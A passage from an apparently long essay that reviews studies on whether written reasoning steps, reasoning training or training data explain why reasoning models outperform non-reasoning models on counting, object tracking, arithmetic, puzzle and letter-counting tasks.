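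accuracy = 2Φ(1 / (2Ns)) − 1.

Setting s to 0.13 makes this 30% at ten records, which matches the median in short passages. But the same value predicts 80% at three records and 15% at twenty, where the observed medians are 100% and 0%. Observed accuracy stays high for longer and then falls more steeply than it would if the blur grew steadily. The formula still explains 83% of the variation in the medians when it is fitted over passages of all lengths and tested on counts left out of the fit.

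Shan and colleagues also trained two very small transformers from scratch to count three chosen characters in scrambled excerpts of Shakespeare. The networks had the same design, inputs and training budget. One learned to list each occurrence before giving the total, and reached 95% accuracy. The other learned to give the total at once and reached 21%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten possible counts. They trained only one network of each kind, so luck may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The gap arose without reinforcement learning, from ordinary next-token training on texts that contain the list.

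### How far a model can count identical items

Dai and Fan tested counting with identical items. They gave each model a row of a's separated by commas and asked for the number of a's as a single integer. The row started with one a and grew by one at a time. They switched tools off because a model that can run code can leave the counting to a program, and the score would then measure the program.

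A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not. Using the first mistake as the limit would be misleading. In 284 of 296 measurements the model still gave a correct answer at some greater length, so the first mistake was usually an isolated slip. Dai and Fan instead look for the cut that best divides the whole record into a mostly right part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose there are n lengths, with r₁ correct answers among the k lengths below the cut and r₂ among the n − k above it. The accuracies on the two sides are p₁ = r₁/k and p₂ = r₂/(n − k), and the logarithm of the record's likelihood is

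r₁ ln p₁ + (k − r₁) ln(1 − p₁) + r₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − r₂) ln(1 − p₂).

The capacity is the cut that makes this largest, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ below it.

For example, suppose a model is right at every length from 1 to 12 except 5, and wrong at every length from 13 to 20 except 15. A cut after 12 gives accuracies of 11/12 and 1/8 and a log-likelihood of about −6.5, better than any other cut. A single accuracy of 12/20 for all lengths gives about −13.5. A cut is justified only if it improves the log-likelihood by more than the logarithm of the number of lengths, which here is ln 20, or about 3.0. The improvement is 7.0, so the capacity is 12 despite the error at 5.

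Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on had the highest, at 627. Accuracy usually fell abruptly. In repeated scans, it dropped from 80% to 20% over a range about a tenth as long as the capacity. Measured capacity can differ by 20 to 30% between scans of the same model, and it also depends on the symbols. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs, whereas the separator would not matter if it counted items in the abstract.

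Dai and Fan could compare 77 hybrid models with reasoning on and off. The median change in capacity was zero, and the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. In half of the pairs, the change was between a loss of three items and a gain of seven, which is within the noise for most models.

Sixteen of the reasoning runs ended when the model used up its 8,192 tokens without answering, so the models' true capacities might be higher than measured. Dai and Fan repeated these runs with four times the token limit. Six then failed by answering wrongly, and the other ten still gave only a lower bound. The median change across all 77 pairs rose from zero to one item.

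The "off" setting only asked models for an answer, though, and some wrote out their counting anyway. The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had a capacity of 320 with reasoning off and the usual token limit. In a side experiment that capped replies at 128 tokens, it began counting in prose and hit the cap in 400 of 460 replies, and its fitted capacity fell to between 39 and 65. Its capacity of 320 therefore came at least partly from written steps, so comparing it with the reasoning mode compares one kind of written counting with another. This can't explain the zero median, because only about 3% of all replies in the main study contained such counting and the typical pair differs enormously in tokens. But it does make the results for some Claude models hard to interpret.

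### Object tracking

The same study found large gains on a task without counting. The model receives the starting locations of four coloured objects and a list of swaps, then has to give the final location of one of the moved objects. Dai and Fan fitted a tracking capacity in the same way, as the number of swaps up to which the model usually answers correctly.

Reasoning raised this capacity in 12 of 13 hybrid models, by a median factor of 4.6. The counting capacity of the same 13 models rose by a factor of only 1.07. Results varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 went from 4 swaps to at least 700, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 97 to at least 300, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 46.

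The factor of 4.6 is rough because the point of failure was well located in only two of the 13 reasoning runs. Among the eight hybrids whose reasoning run gave either a firm value or a firm lower bound, the median factor was 3.0. The direction of the difference is still hard to doubt, and it agrees with the theory about following swaps.

### Can the model name each item and find it again?

Dai and Fan explain the contrast with their argument about identical items, which is that reasoning steps help when the model can name each item and find it again. Swaps and city records each have distinct wording that the model can use to find them, but every "a" in a long row of them is the same.

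Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In one study, reasoning raised Gemma-4-26B's accuracy on five records in a long text from 43% to 93%, but in the other it did not help the model count more identical items. Claude Sonnet 5, which lost count of a's at 89, kept a correct running total through 320 written additions and subtractions, the most that Dai and Fan tried. That task also requires the model to carry one number through hundreds of updates, but each update has its own line. Keystroke decoding and Gomoku fit too, since a model can write out each key or square with its position. R1's poor table alignment might also fit, because aligning a table requires producing the right number of identical spaces, but this is weak evidence because o4-mini and GPT-5 improved at alignment.

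The account predicts that steps shouldn't help any of the hybrid models count identical items, so their individual results are a stricter test of it than the median.

| Model | Capacity, reasoning off | Reasoning on | Reasoning on, four times the token limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | at least 80 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15 | at least 28 | at least 84 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 15 | 30 | not repeated |
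| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 36 | at least 96 | 121 |
| GLM-5 | 40 | 40 | not repeated |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 40 | 41 | not repeated |
| Gemma-4-26B | 83 | at least 41 | at least 40 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision | 139 | at least 76 | at least 106 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 364 | 364 | not repeated |

Capacity rose by more than half in seven of the 77 models: six DeepSeek models and GLM-4.7-Flash. These seven include every hybrid that could count no more than 15 items directly. DeepSeek-V3.2's capacity rose from 12 to 80, which noise of 20 or 30% can't explain, so it did use written steps to count identical items.

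The strict form of the explanation is therefore wrong, but a weaker form may still hold, in which a model can keep its place among identical items for a while as it writes, but not for hundreds of them. If so, written counting has its own limit. It helps a model whose direct counting breaks down early, and does little for one that already counts further directly than in writing. Dai and Fan similarly describe reasoning as a different mechanism with its own capacity. However, how far a model can count directly doesn't predict its gain very well. GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-27B could count only 40 items directly and gained almost nothing, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 started at 36 and reached 121.

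The two models that lost more than a third of their capacity, Gemma-4-26B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Vision, provide little evidence about the explanation because they ran out of tokens, which is a different problem from losing one's place in the row. Their reasoning capacities are therefore lower bounds. When Dai and Fan ran Gemma on their own machines, it counted the row in its written reasoning, did not accept the total, and counted again in groups until it reached the token limit.

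Dai and Fan also asked Claude Sonnet 5 to copy the row of a's exactly, and it succeeded up to 448 items, five times its counting capacity of 89. To copy 448 identical items and stop at the right point, a model has to keep some track of how far it has got. It should then be able to number the items as it copies and count correctly well past 89. Something other than losing its place must therefore limit its counting. Perhaps adding numbers disrupts whatever keeps the copy on course, or the model doesn't choose this method. The gap was much smaller in Gemini 3.7 Flash, the only other model they tested, where copying failed at 420 items and counting at 352.

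The studies also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. Shan and colleagues tested at most 20 records, and at 20 the median direct accuracy was zero. Most models easily count 20 identical items directly. Qwen3-8B, which is in both studies, has a direct capacity of 25 a's. Scattered records are therefore harder to count directly than identical items. They are also easier to list, and either difference would produce a bigger gain from reasoning. A fairer test would use the same models and counts, and vary only whether the items have distinct names. None of the three studies did this.

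### Averages that depend on a few large counts

Exact-match scoring treats 99 and 3 as equally wrong when the correct answer is 100. Average error distinguishes them, but it can mislead more badly in a comparison of two models, because one very large count can dominate it. *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues, 2026) asks counting questions about images, documents and sound recordings, and tells every model to reply with only a number. Its 5,888 questions about documents have a median answer of 4, a mean of 120 and a maximum of 71,176. A model that answered zero to the question with the largest count and got all the others right would have an average error of about 12, three times the median answer.

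In their image results, GPT-5, a reasoning model, gave the exact count for 16.8% of questions, and GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, for 16.6%. But GPT-5's average error was 54 and GPT-4o's was 43, which makes the older model look clearly better. The difference comes from images with more than 100 objects, where GPT-5's average error was 312 and GPT-4o's was 238. On images with up to ten objects, the average errors were 2.5 and 2.4. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are not a matched pair, but the same distortion can affect two modes of one model. If the two modes have similar exact scores but different average errors, the most likely reason is a handful of enormous counts.

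### From a difference in scores to its cause

These comparisons show that written steps make some models much more accurate on some tasks, but they can't show that a model has come to represent the task better. Comparing a hybrid model with and without reasoning tests only the effect of the written steps. V3 and R1 also differ in training, and their scores can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of writing more.

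On the Gomoku task, o4-mini at low effort wrote about as much per board as V3, roughly 2,100 tokens against 2,200. It led V3 by 24 points on horizontal and vertical lines and by 12 on diagonals. R1 wrote six times as much as V3 and led it by 40 and 51 points respectively. o4-mini's smaller lead suggests that a good part of R1's advantage could disappear if V3 were allowed, or made, to write as much. It doesn't measure what reasoning training adds, because o4-mini and V3 come from different companies and differ in many other ways.

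## Whether extra computation at answer time explains the difference

R1 beat V3 on most character tasks, but it also wrote up to a hundred times as many tokens. If V3 could catch up by writing more, its lower scores would not be evidence that it represents the task worse. This is hard to test because non-reasoning models often write out steps without being asked, and it is not obvious what counts as giving two models the same amount of computation.

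### Non-reasoning models that reason anyway

Ariel and colleagues compared requested and forced answers with prompted step-by-step reasoning in their 29 open-weight models. Forced answers were limited to 16 tokens. Of the requested answers, 43% exceeded that length in both grade-school and competition mathematics, as did 32% on a set of logic and language tasks. On the grade-school problems, some models never exceeded it and others always did.

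Some long replies only restated the question, but about two-thirds of those in mathematics contained a real step, such as a calculation, compared with at most 1% of short replies. On the competition problems that models answered at length, the long replies were right 38% of the time, compared with 18% for forced answers and 47% for prompted reasoning. The wording of the prompt also affected the length of replies. When it didn't mention working, nearly every reply to the grade-school problems was long. The accuracy of forced answers stayed between 23% and 25% under all six wordings.

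This explains most of the odd result for Qwen4-Max, which gained 2.7 points from written steps by one measure and 16.0 by the other. Suppose a model scores S with prompted steps and F when forced, and a share w of its requested answers are long. If the long ones are as accurate as prompted reasoning and the short ones as accurate as forced answers, its requested accuracy is wS + (1 − w)F. The gain from steps, measured against requested answers, is then

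S − [wS + (1 − w)F] = (1 − w)(S − F).

For Qwen4-Max, S − F was 16.0 points and w was 79%, so the formula gives a gain of 16.0 × 0.21, or about 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 3.9. Qwen4-Max seemed to gain little from written steps mainly because it was already writing them. Anyone who saw only the 2.7-point gain would think that written steps matter little, and would attribute too much of a reasoning model's lead to its training.

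Models differ in how often they write long replies when asked for a bare answer, so the type of direct answer used for comparison can change which of two models appears to gain more from writing out steps. The order reversed for about one pair in five on each of the three benchmarks. Two larger models that Ariel and colleagues tested separately show how this happens. On grade-school problems, Llama 3.1 70B gained 39 points over its requested answers and Mistral Large 3 gained 40. Over forced answers, Llama gained 61 points and Mistral 41. Llama had written long replies to 41% of the requests for a bare answer, and Mistral to almost none.

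Forced answers have problems too. One Qwen model scored 36% on competition problems when asked for a bare answer and 51% when the experimenters wrote the start of its reply, even though it hardly ever wrote out working when asked for a bare answer. A forced answer also isn't strictly the product of a single pass, because sixteen tokens leave room for several.

Even this imperfect control is disappearing for the strongest models. According to Ariel and colleagues, the current flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reason by default and no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. An experimenter can still ask for only the answer, but the model may reason at length first. Outsiders therefore can't test how these models answer without reasoning, unless the developer lets them begin the reply and skip the reasoning. Clean comparisons must mostly use open or older models.

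### Puzzles at equal token budgets

An experimenter can also let both models write the same amount, instead of stopping the ordinary model from writing. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* with DeepSeek's R1 and V3, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its extended reasoning on and off. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

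A non-reasoning model writes shorter answers, so the same number of tokens buys it more attempts. Shojaee and colleagues therefore scored the models by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. The results fell into three ranges of difficulty:

| Puzzle size | Result at equal tokens |
|---|---|
| Small | Non-reasoning models level or ahead |
| Medium | Reasoning models ahead |
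| Large | Both at zero, whatever the budget |

Reasoning and non-reasoning models scored about the same on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. The reasoning models scored higher on the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition for school students, and their lead was larger on the 2025 problems.

The medium range matters most here because there is a gap even at equal tokens, which the quantity of text can't explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a hybrid model with the same training in both modes, so the gap between them must come from how it uses the tokens. One long attempt probably achieves more than several short ones because the model can notice and undo a wrong move. But R1 and V3 differ in training, so R1's lead could come from the same advantage of long attempts or from something it learned about solving such puzzles, and the experiment doesn't show which.

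### The dispute over the puzzle results

The zero scores on large puzzles attracted the most criticism, and a revised version of the paper answers several objections.

The first objection is that the models ran out of tokens. A Tower of Hanoi with N disks needs at least 2^N − 1 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, twelve disks need about 41,000 tokens and thirteen need 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues dropped all puzzles with more than twelve disks. They also note that the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, well within the limit, and that the first wrong move usually came early in the solution. This evidence convincingly answers the objection for the remaining puzzles.

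Critics also argued that a long list of moves gives more opportunities for a random error. Shojaee and colleagues reran R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, and its accuracy still collapsed. It did slightly worse than with the usual random sampling, failing at eight disks instead of solving 18% of those puzzles. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, since the most likely token can also be wrong. Each new disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so even a steady error rate looks like a sudden collapse. A model that errs on 1% of moves would solve 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and practically none with ten disks.

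The position of the first error is better evidence for their side. With eight disks, the first error typically came around move 40. If the error rate were a constant 1 in 40, a model would solve fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but Claude solved nearly all of them. Claude also made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve. So errors seem to become more frequent as the puzzle grows, even near the start of a solution, and the collapse does not happen only because longer solutions leave more chances for error.

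The objection about River Crossing was correct. In this puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs, the puzzle can be solved only if the boat holds at least four people. Shojaee and colleagues had allowed only three, so they had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles, and they removed these cases. The main result for River Crossing still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

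Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but they still failed at about the same puzzle size. Critics suggested that the models already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, which would make this result uninformative, so the researchers repeated the test on a less familiar puzzle about swapping rows of checkers. The result was similar. The models seem to have trouble executing many dependent steps rather than finding the method. A reasoning model can therefore have a written procedure that it follows on small puzzles but can't follow reliably on large ones.

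### Skipping the preliminary reasoning

Reasoning models normally explore a problem at length before writing up a solution. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* tested whether this exploration improves answers enough to justify the extra tokens. The experimenters took a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 and filled the space for its preliminary reasoning with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished, so the model went straight to its solution. To equalise token budgets, they cut off each reply at a set length and made the model give its final answer immediately.

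With 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a mathematics competition for school students, the model scored 51.3% when it skipped the exploration and 28.9% when it didn't. With around 3,500 tokens, exploring was generally better for a single attempt, but skipping was better with two or more. With no token limit, skipping matched the normal mode on two benchmarks of formal proofs, which a computer checks, while using less than a third of the tokens.

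The model wrote out its working in both settings, so the low-budget figures measure how quickly each way of writing reaches an answer, and they don't show that written steps are useless. In the normal mode, the interruption at 700 tokens often comes while the model is still exploring, so it has to guess.

### What one calculation costs

Arithmetic shows how much a model may need to write to do a task with simple, fixed rules. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) gave eight leading models calculations with numbers of up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. The table compares GPT-5 at its lowest and highest reasoning settings and gives the average number of tokens per problem.

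| Calculation | Lowest setting | Tokens | Highest setting | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 76.6% | 21 | 98.4% | 3,779 |
| Multiplication | 14.2% | 21 | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Division | 6.6% | 22 | 91.4% | 16,165 |
| Standard deviation | 3.8% | 21 | 34.4% | 19,709 |
| Powers and roots | 2.4% | 21 | 46.8% | 28,086 |

At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 wrote little more than the answer and got 14% of multiplications right. Raising only that setting brought its accuracy to 98%, which is evidence that written steps can greatly improve a model's results without any difference in training. Kreitner and colleagues couldn't rule out that closed models secretly used a calculator. However, DeepSeek V3.1, whose weights are public, followed the same pattern, getting 20% of multiplications right with 12 tokens and 64% with almost 7,000. Written steps made little difference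 on easier tasks, such as picking out the largest or smallest number in a short list, which GPT-5 did correctly 99% of the time without them.

The number of tokens doesn't determine accuracy. GPT OSS 120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, got 87% of multiplications right with 1,820 tokens, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 28% right with 13,698. Gemini splits numbers into single digits and GPT OSS into groups of up to three, but this could account for at most a threefold difference in length. Multiplying two 15-digit numbers by hand takes 225 single-digit products and some additions, which an efficient procedure could fit into a few thousand tokens at most. Gemini used more than enough tokens for this, so its low accuracy came from how it used them.

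A network can multiply numbers without writing out steps. Multiplication belongs to TC0, the class of problems that the theory doesn't rule out solving in a single pass, and Kreitner and colleagues trained a small network that multiplies this way. The network has 117 million weights and receives each number as one token containing its binary digits. It gave the correct product 97.8% of the time, the same score GPT-5 reached after 8,749 tokens. A network of the same design got 29% with conventional tokens. The specialised network had trained on a vast number of multiplication problems, so a general-purpose model can't be expected to match it. But its success shows that a network can acquire a much better internal task model for multiplication, and that GPT-5's thousands of tokens compensate for lacking one.

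### Tokens without content

Written steps give a model more forward passes before it answers and a record of intermediate results. Researchers separate the two effects by replacing the steps with filler, such as a row of dots, which provides the extra passes without the record.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared written reasoning with filler dots on eight multiple-choice tests, using a model with 175 billion weights. Written steps raised its accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, but dots didn't raise its accuracy on any of the tests, even when they took up as many tokens as the longest written reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then found that small transformers could learn to use filler if they were trained to. On some artificial problems, they reached perfect accuracy with dots but did badly when they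 had to answer at once.

Some newer models benefit without any such training. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) inserted dots, counting sequences or the alphabet between a question and its answer. They tested DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 (a large open model from Moonshot AI) and Kimi K2.5, a later version with reasoning training. They blocked K2.5's written reasoning by giving it an empty reasoning section.

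| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another to it | 54% → 72% | – | – |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% | 39% → 48% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% | – |
| Solve a chain of simple equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% | 31% → 46% |

These gains seem to come from computation rather than from the prompt looking different. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because computation at those positions can't use the question that follows. On the first task, DeepSeek V3 also scored about ten points lower when the filler was scrambled numbers or letters than when it was ordered ones.

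Filler provides only part of the computation that written steps do. Thirty dots add thirty positions where the network can work in parallel, but they don't carry results from the top layer back to the bottom, so they don't lengthen the chain of dependent operations. Measurements inside DeepSeek V3 are consistent with this. When the model solved the equations over dots, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when it answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. When it wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. A null result with filler, like that of Lanham and colleagues, therefore can't show that extra computation is useless, because filler adds only parallel computation.

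Kimi K2 and K2.5 gained similar amounts from filler, so the ability to use blank positions doesn't depend on reasoning training. When answering directly, without filler, K2.5 scored 12 points higher than K2 on adding two recalled numbers and 13 points higher on the equations. This could reflect a better internal state, but it's weak evidence about reasoning training, because K2.5 is a later release and may differ from K2 in many other ways.

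### Why equal tokens is a disputable standard

Giving two models the same token limit can put a model that has learned to write at length at a disadvantage. Ariel and colleagues tested eight hybrid models on competition mathematics, once with reasoning mode on and once with it off and a prompt to work step by step. With a limit of 3,072 tokens, step-by-step prompting scored 90% and reasoning mode 52%, because replies that hit the limit counted as wrong. Raising the limit tenfold brought reasoning mode up to 85%, though three of the eight models still often ran out of tokens. Among the other five, reasoning mode averaged 97% and step-by-step prompting 89%.

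Which mode does better therefore depends on the limit, even though both share the same weights. A low limit can stop the reasoning mode partway through a long exploration that would have led to a correct answer. Raising the limit doesn't help the ordinary mode much, because it usually stops once it has an answer.

Experimenters can use up the ordinary model's remaining tokens by letting it try again, as Shojaee and colleagues did, but this changes what they measure. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is right, and someone who needs a single answer may not know which attempt to pick. It also rewards guessing when there are few plausible answers. If a word has three r's and a model guesses at random between two, three and four, at least one of five guesses will be right 87% of the time. These problems matter less for the Tower of Hanoi, where a list of 127 moves is too long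 to guess, or for formal proofs, where a computer can check which attempt is valid.

Separate attempts also can't build on each other. Ten attempts of 1,000 tokens add up to 10,000, but none of them can finish a task that takes 5,000 dependent steps. If a problem depends on finding the right idea, ten fresh starts may be better than one long attempt that begins badly. One long attempt also uses more computation than ten short ones with the same total length, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. Not counting the tokens in the question, a text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million pairs in which one token attends to another, while ten texts of 1,000 tokens have about 5 million in total.

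Plotting each model's accuracy against tokens over the whole range of budgets would be more informative. If the reasoning-trained model were ahead at every budget, the amount of writing could not explain its lead. In the available comparisons, which model leads tends to change with the budget or the difficulty. Sometimes more tokens don't improve results at all, as when the hybrids used 224 times as many but counted rows of a's no further.

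One comparison suggests that training adds something beyond longer output. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* compared a distilled reasoning model with an ordinary Qwen model of the same size and design. The distilled model did clearly better on both years of AIME, on programming and on formal proofs, even when it skipped its preliminary reasoning. On AMC 2023 and a set of olympiad problems, the ordinary model did as well when it had enough attempts. Both models wrote out solutions, so the difference is evidence that the distilled model has a better procedure for working in writing, rather than a better internal state. The experimenters also didn't equalise the length of those solutions.

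## Whether training data explain the difference

The distilled model beat an ordinary Qwen model of the same size even without reasoning first, but it had also been trained on different examples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek fine-tuned its Qwen-based distilled models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1. So premise 2 of the original argument, that the two models had similar training data, needs to be checked for actual pairs of models.

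### How similar the data are in real pairs

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 look well matched because both come from the same pretrained model, V3-Base, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. However, their post-training differs. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first built several intermediate reasoning models, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 other examples. A final round of reinforcement learning produced R1.

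V3's post-training resembled R1's more than the label "non-reasoning" implies. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes fine-tuning V3 on 1.5 million examples. For those on mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, DeepSeek started with answers from an internal version of R1. These were accurate but long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek trained specialist models on a mixture of R1's answers and ordinary ones, then fine-tuned V3 on the best of the specialists' more concise answers. V3 also went through reinforcement learning, partly with a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1's training in turn reused non-reasoning examples from V3's fine-tuning set. Even V3-Base had been trained on other models' reasoning, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers by OpenAI's models.

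V3 has therefore had a fair amount of reasoning training, so comparing it with R1 shows the effect of additional training. The comparison probably understates the effect of such training on a model that has had none. DeepSeek measured part of this effect on an older model, V2.5, by replacing short worked solutions in its training data with ones derived from R1. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, but the average answer doubled in length. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, accuracy rose from 31.1% to 37.4% while answers grew by only 9%, so the new data seem to have improved the content of those answers as well as making them longer.

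OLMo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is easier to check because the institute has published the training data for every stage. It has a Think version and an Instruct version, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, call Instruct a non-reasoning model. But they built Instruct from the Think model as it stood after its first round of fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, rather than directly from the pretrained base, because this gave better results. Instruct has therefore also been trained on reasoning traces. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between gambles, notes that the 7-billion-weight Instruct model was built this way, but suggests that the choices of the Think and Instruct models at that size may still diverge most at the first round of fine-tuning.

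Instruct also went through reinforcement learning with checkable answers. At 32 billion weights, it scored 8.2% on the 2025 AIME problems after fine-tuning and 57.9% at the end of post-training, compared with 78.1% for Think. The 20-point gap reflects differences in later training and in how the two models answer. It can't show how a model with no reasoning training would do.

The distilled models also come from different kinds of base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) lists a Qwen model specialised in mathematics as the base of the smallest distilled model, and general Qwen models as the bases of the two largest. Comparing the smallest with a general Qwen model therefore mixes the effect of distillation with that of the mathematical specialisation.

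Outsiders can only guess which models OpenAI's reasoning models were built from. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning models it studied most likely took less than 20% more training computation than their non-reasoning counterparts. Even a small amount of extra training can matter a great deal if it contains the right examples, and OpenAI hasn't published what it added.

### A famous question and a less famous one

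Later models may have learned the answer for "strawberry" from their training data. In August 2025, just after GPT-5 came out, users noticed that it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. A blogger then asked each of ten popular models the "strawberry" question 100 times and the "blueberry" question 274 times.

Nine of the ten models were right about "strawberry" every time. The exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sometimes answered two or four. Most models also got a perfect score on "blueberry", but GPT-5 Chat was often wrong, and in one reply it supported its count by spelling the word "blueberrby". Reasoning models made mistakes too. Gemini 2.5 Pro once counted three b's in its written reasoning, and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b once counted one.

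This suggests that GPT-5 Chat had learned something specific to "strawberry". Its usual wrong answer, three, is what a model would give if it reused the answer for "strawberry" on the other word. But the trial doesn't prove this, because nobody searched the training data. The two words also differ in their tokens and the positions of their letters, and either difference could make one word harder. A better test would use many words matched on tokenization and letter position, only some of them famous.

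The trial also gives little evidence that counting letters takes a reasoning model. Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 spelled out "blueberry" in their replies, marked each b and reached the right total without separate reasoning. GPT-5 Chat began several of its correct answers with a wrong count, then corrected it after going through the letters.

### Practice at mathematics, code and counting

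Xu and Ma found that models specialised in mathematics, theorem proving or code counted letters no better than general models from the same families. If practice at hard reasoning gave a model a better grasp of simple tasks, the specialised models should have done better. The code models were perfect, however, when asked to write a program that did the counting. Prompting models to work in steps helped much more than specialised training. Llama 3, for example, counted two a's in "confusable" when it answered directly, but correctly counted one after listing the letters.

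The comparison with specialised models is rough. Some of these models were not trained from the general models they were compared with. Xu and Ma compared Qwen2 Math with Qwen 1.5, an earlier generation, and Codestral, which has 22 billion weights, with a Mistral model that has 7 billion. They also limited answers to 128 tokens, which could cut off a mathematics model in the middle of a long solution.

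Training on the counting task itself had a large effect. Xu and Ma fine-tuned Llama 3 on 10,000 examples of one task at a time, with the steps written out in each answer, then tested it on the other tasks.

| Training | Counting a given letter | Length of a word | Number of distinct letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 74.6% | 57.8% |
| Counting a given letter | 70.4% | 64.4% | 35.0% |
| Length of a word | 28.2% | 74.2% | 22.8% |
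| Number of distinct letters | 45.0% | 39.4% | 87.2% |

A model can do all three tasks by spelling the word and then going through its letters. If the training had improved how Llama represents the letters of a word, the other scores should have risen too. Most of them fell, so Llama probably learned a routine for one form of question. A modest amount of data could therefore make one model look much better than another on the strawberry question without making it better at closely related ones.

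The letter-counting column is less informative than it looks, though. Xu and Ma always asked about a letter that occurs in the word, and it occurred 1.22 times on average. Since the minimum is one, the correct answer must be one for at least 78% of the words. A model that always answered "one" would beat the fine-tuned Llama, and part of Llama's gain may come from learning that one is the usual answer. The score also depends on how the question is worded. Llama without this fine-tuning scored between 22% and 55% across six phrasings of the same question.

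### Ability and reliability

Distillation gives a model new examples to imitate, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts. It could improve by discovering new methods or by using methods it already has more often. First-try accuracy can't separate these, so researchers also measure pass@k with a large k. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

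pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem on p = 2% of attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises p to 60%. Judged on a single attempt, the model seems to have gained a skill it almost entirely lacked, but its chance of success within 128 attempts has only risen from about 92% to nearly 100%, because it could already find a solution.

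Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this measure to pretrained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama families and to versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The versions with reinforcement learning did better with few attempts. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On one of these, Minerva, the original 32-billion-weight model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

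Training can raise average accuracy and lower pass@k simply by making the model's answers less varied. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. If training raises that rate to 90% for the first problem and lowers it to zero for the second, average first-try accuracy rises from 10% to 45%, while the share of problems solved within 128 attempts falls from practically 100% to 50%.

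The untrained models could have reached some answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The untrained and trained models had each solved 25. The untrained model had written at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23. On hard AIME problems, the figures were 5 out of 6 for the untrained model, leaving out one ambiguous case, and 4 out of 6 for the trained one. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests and guessing rarely works. Yue and colleagues also found that the untrained models assigned reasonable probability to the solutions the trained ones wrote. They conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, made models better at picking out correct solutions but taught them no new kinds of reasoning, whereas distillation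 could. Similarly, the earlier version of the model in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* could solve all 29 of the grade-school problems within 64 tries.

One reply is that pass@k with a large k is a strange measure of ability. A student who does long division correctly once in fifty attempts hasn't mastered it. Reliably choosing the right next step is a large part of having a good procedure, and reinforcement learning clearly improves that. So Yue and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that the training supplies new concepts, but the trained model could still have a better procedure.

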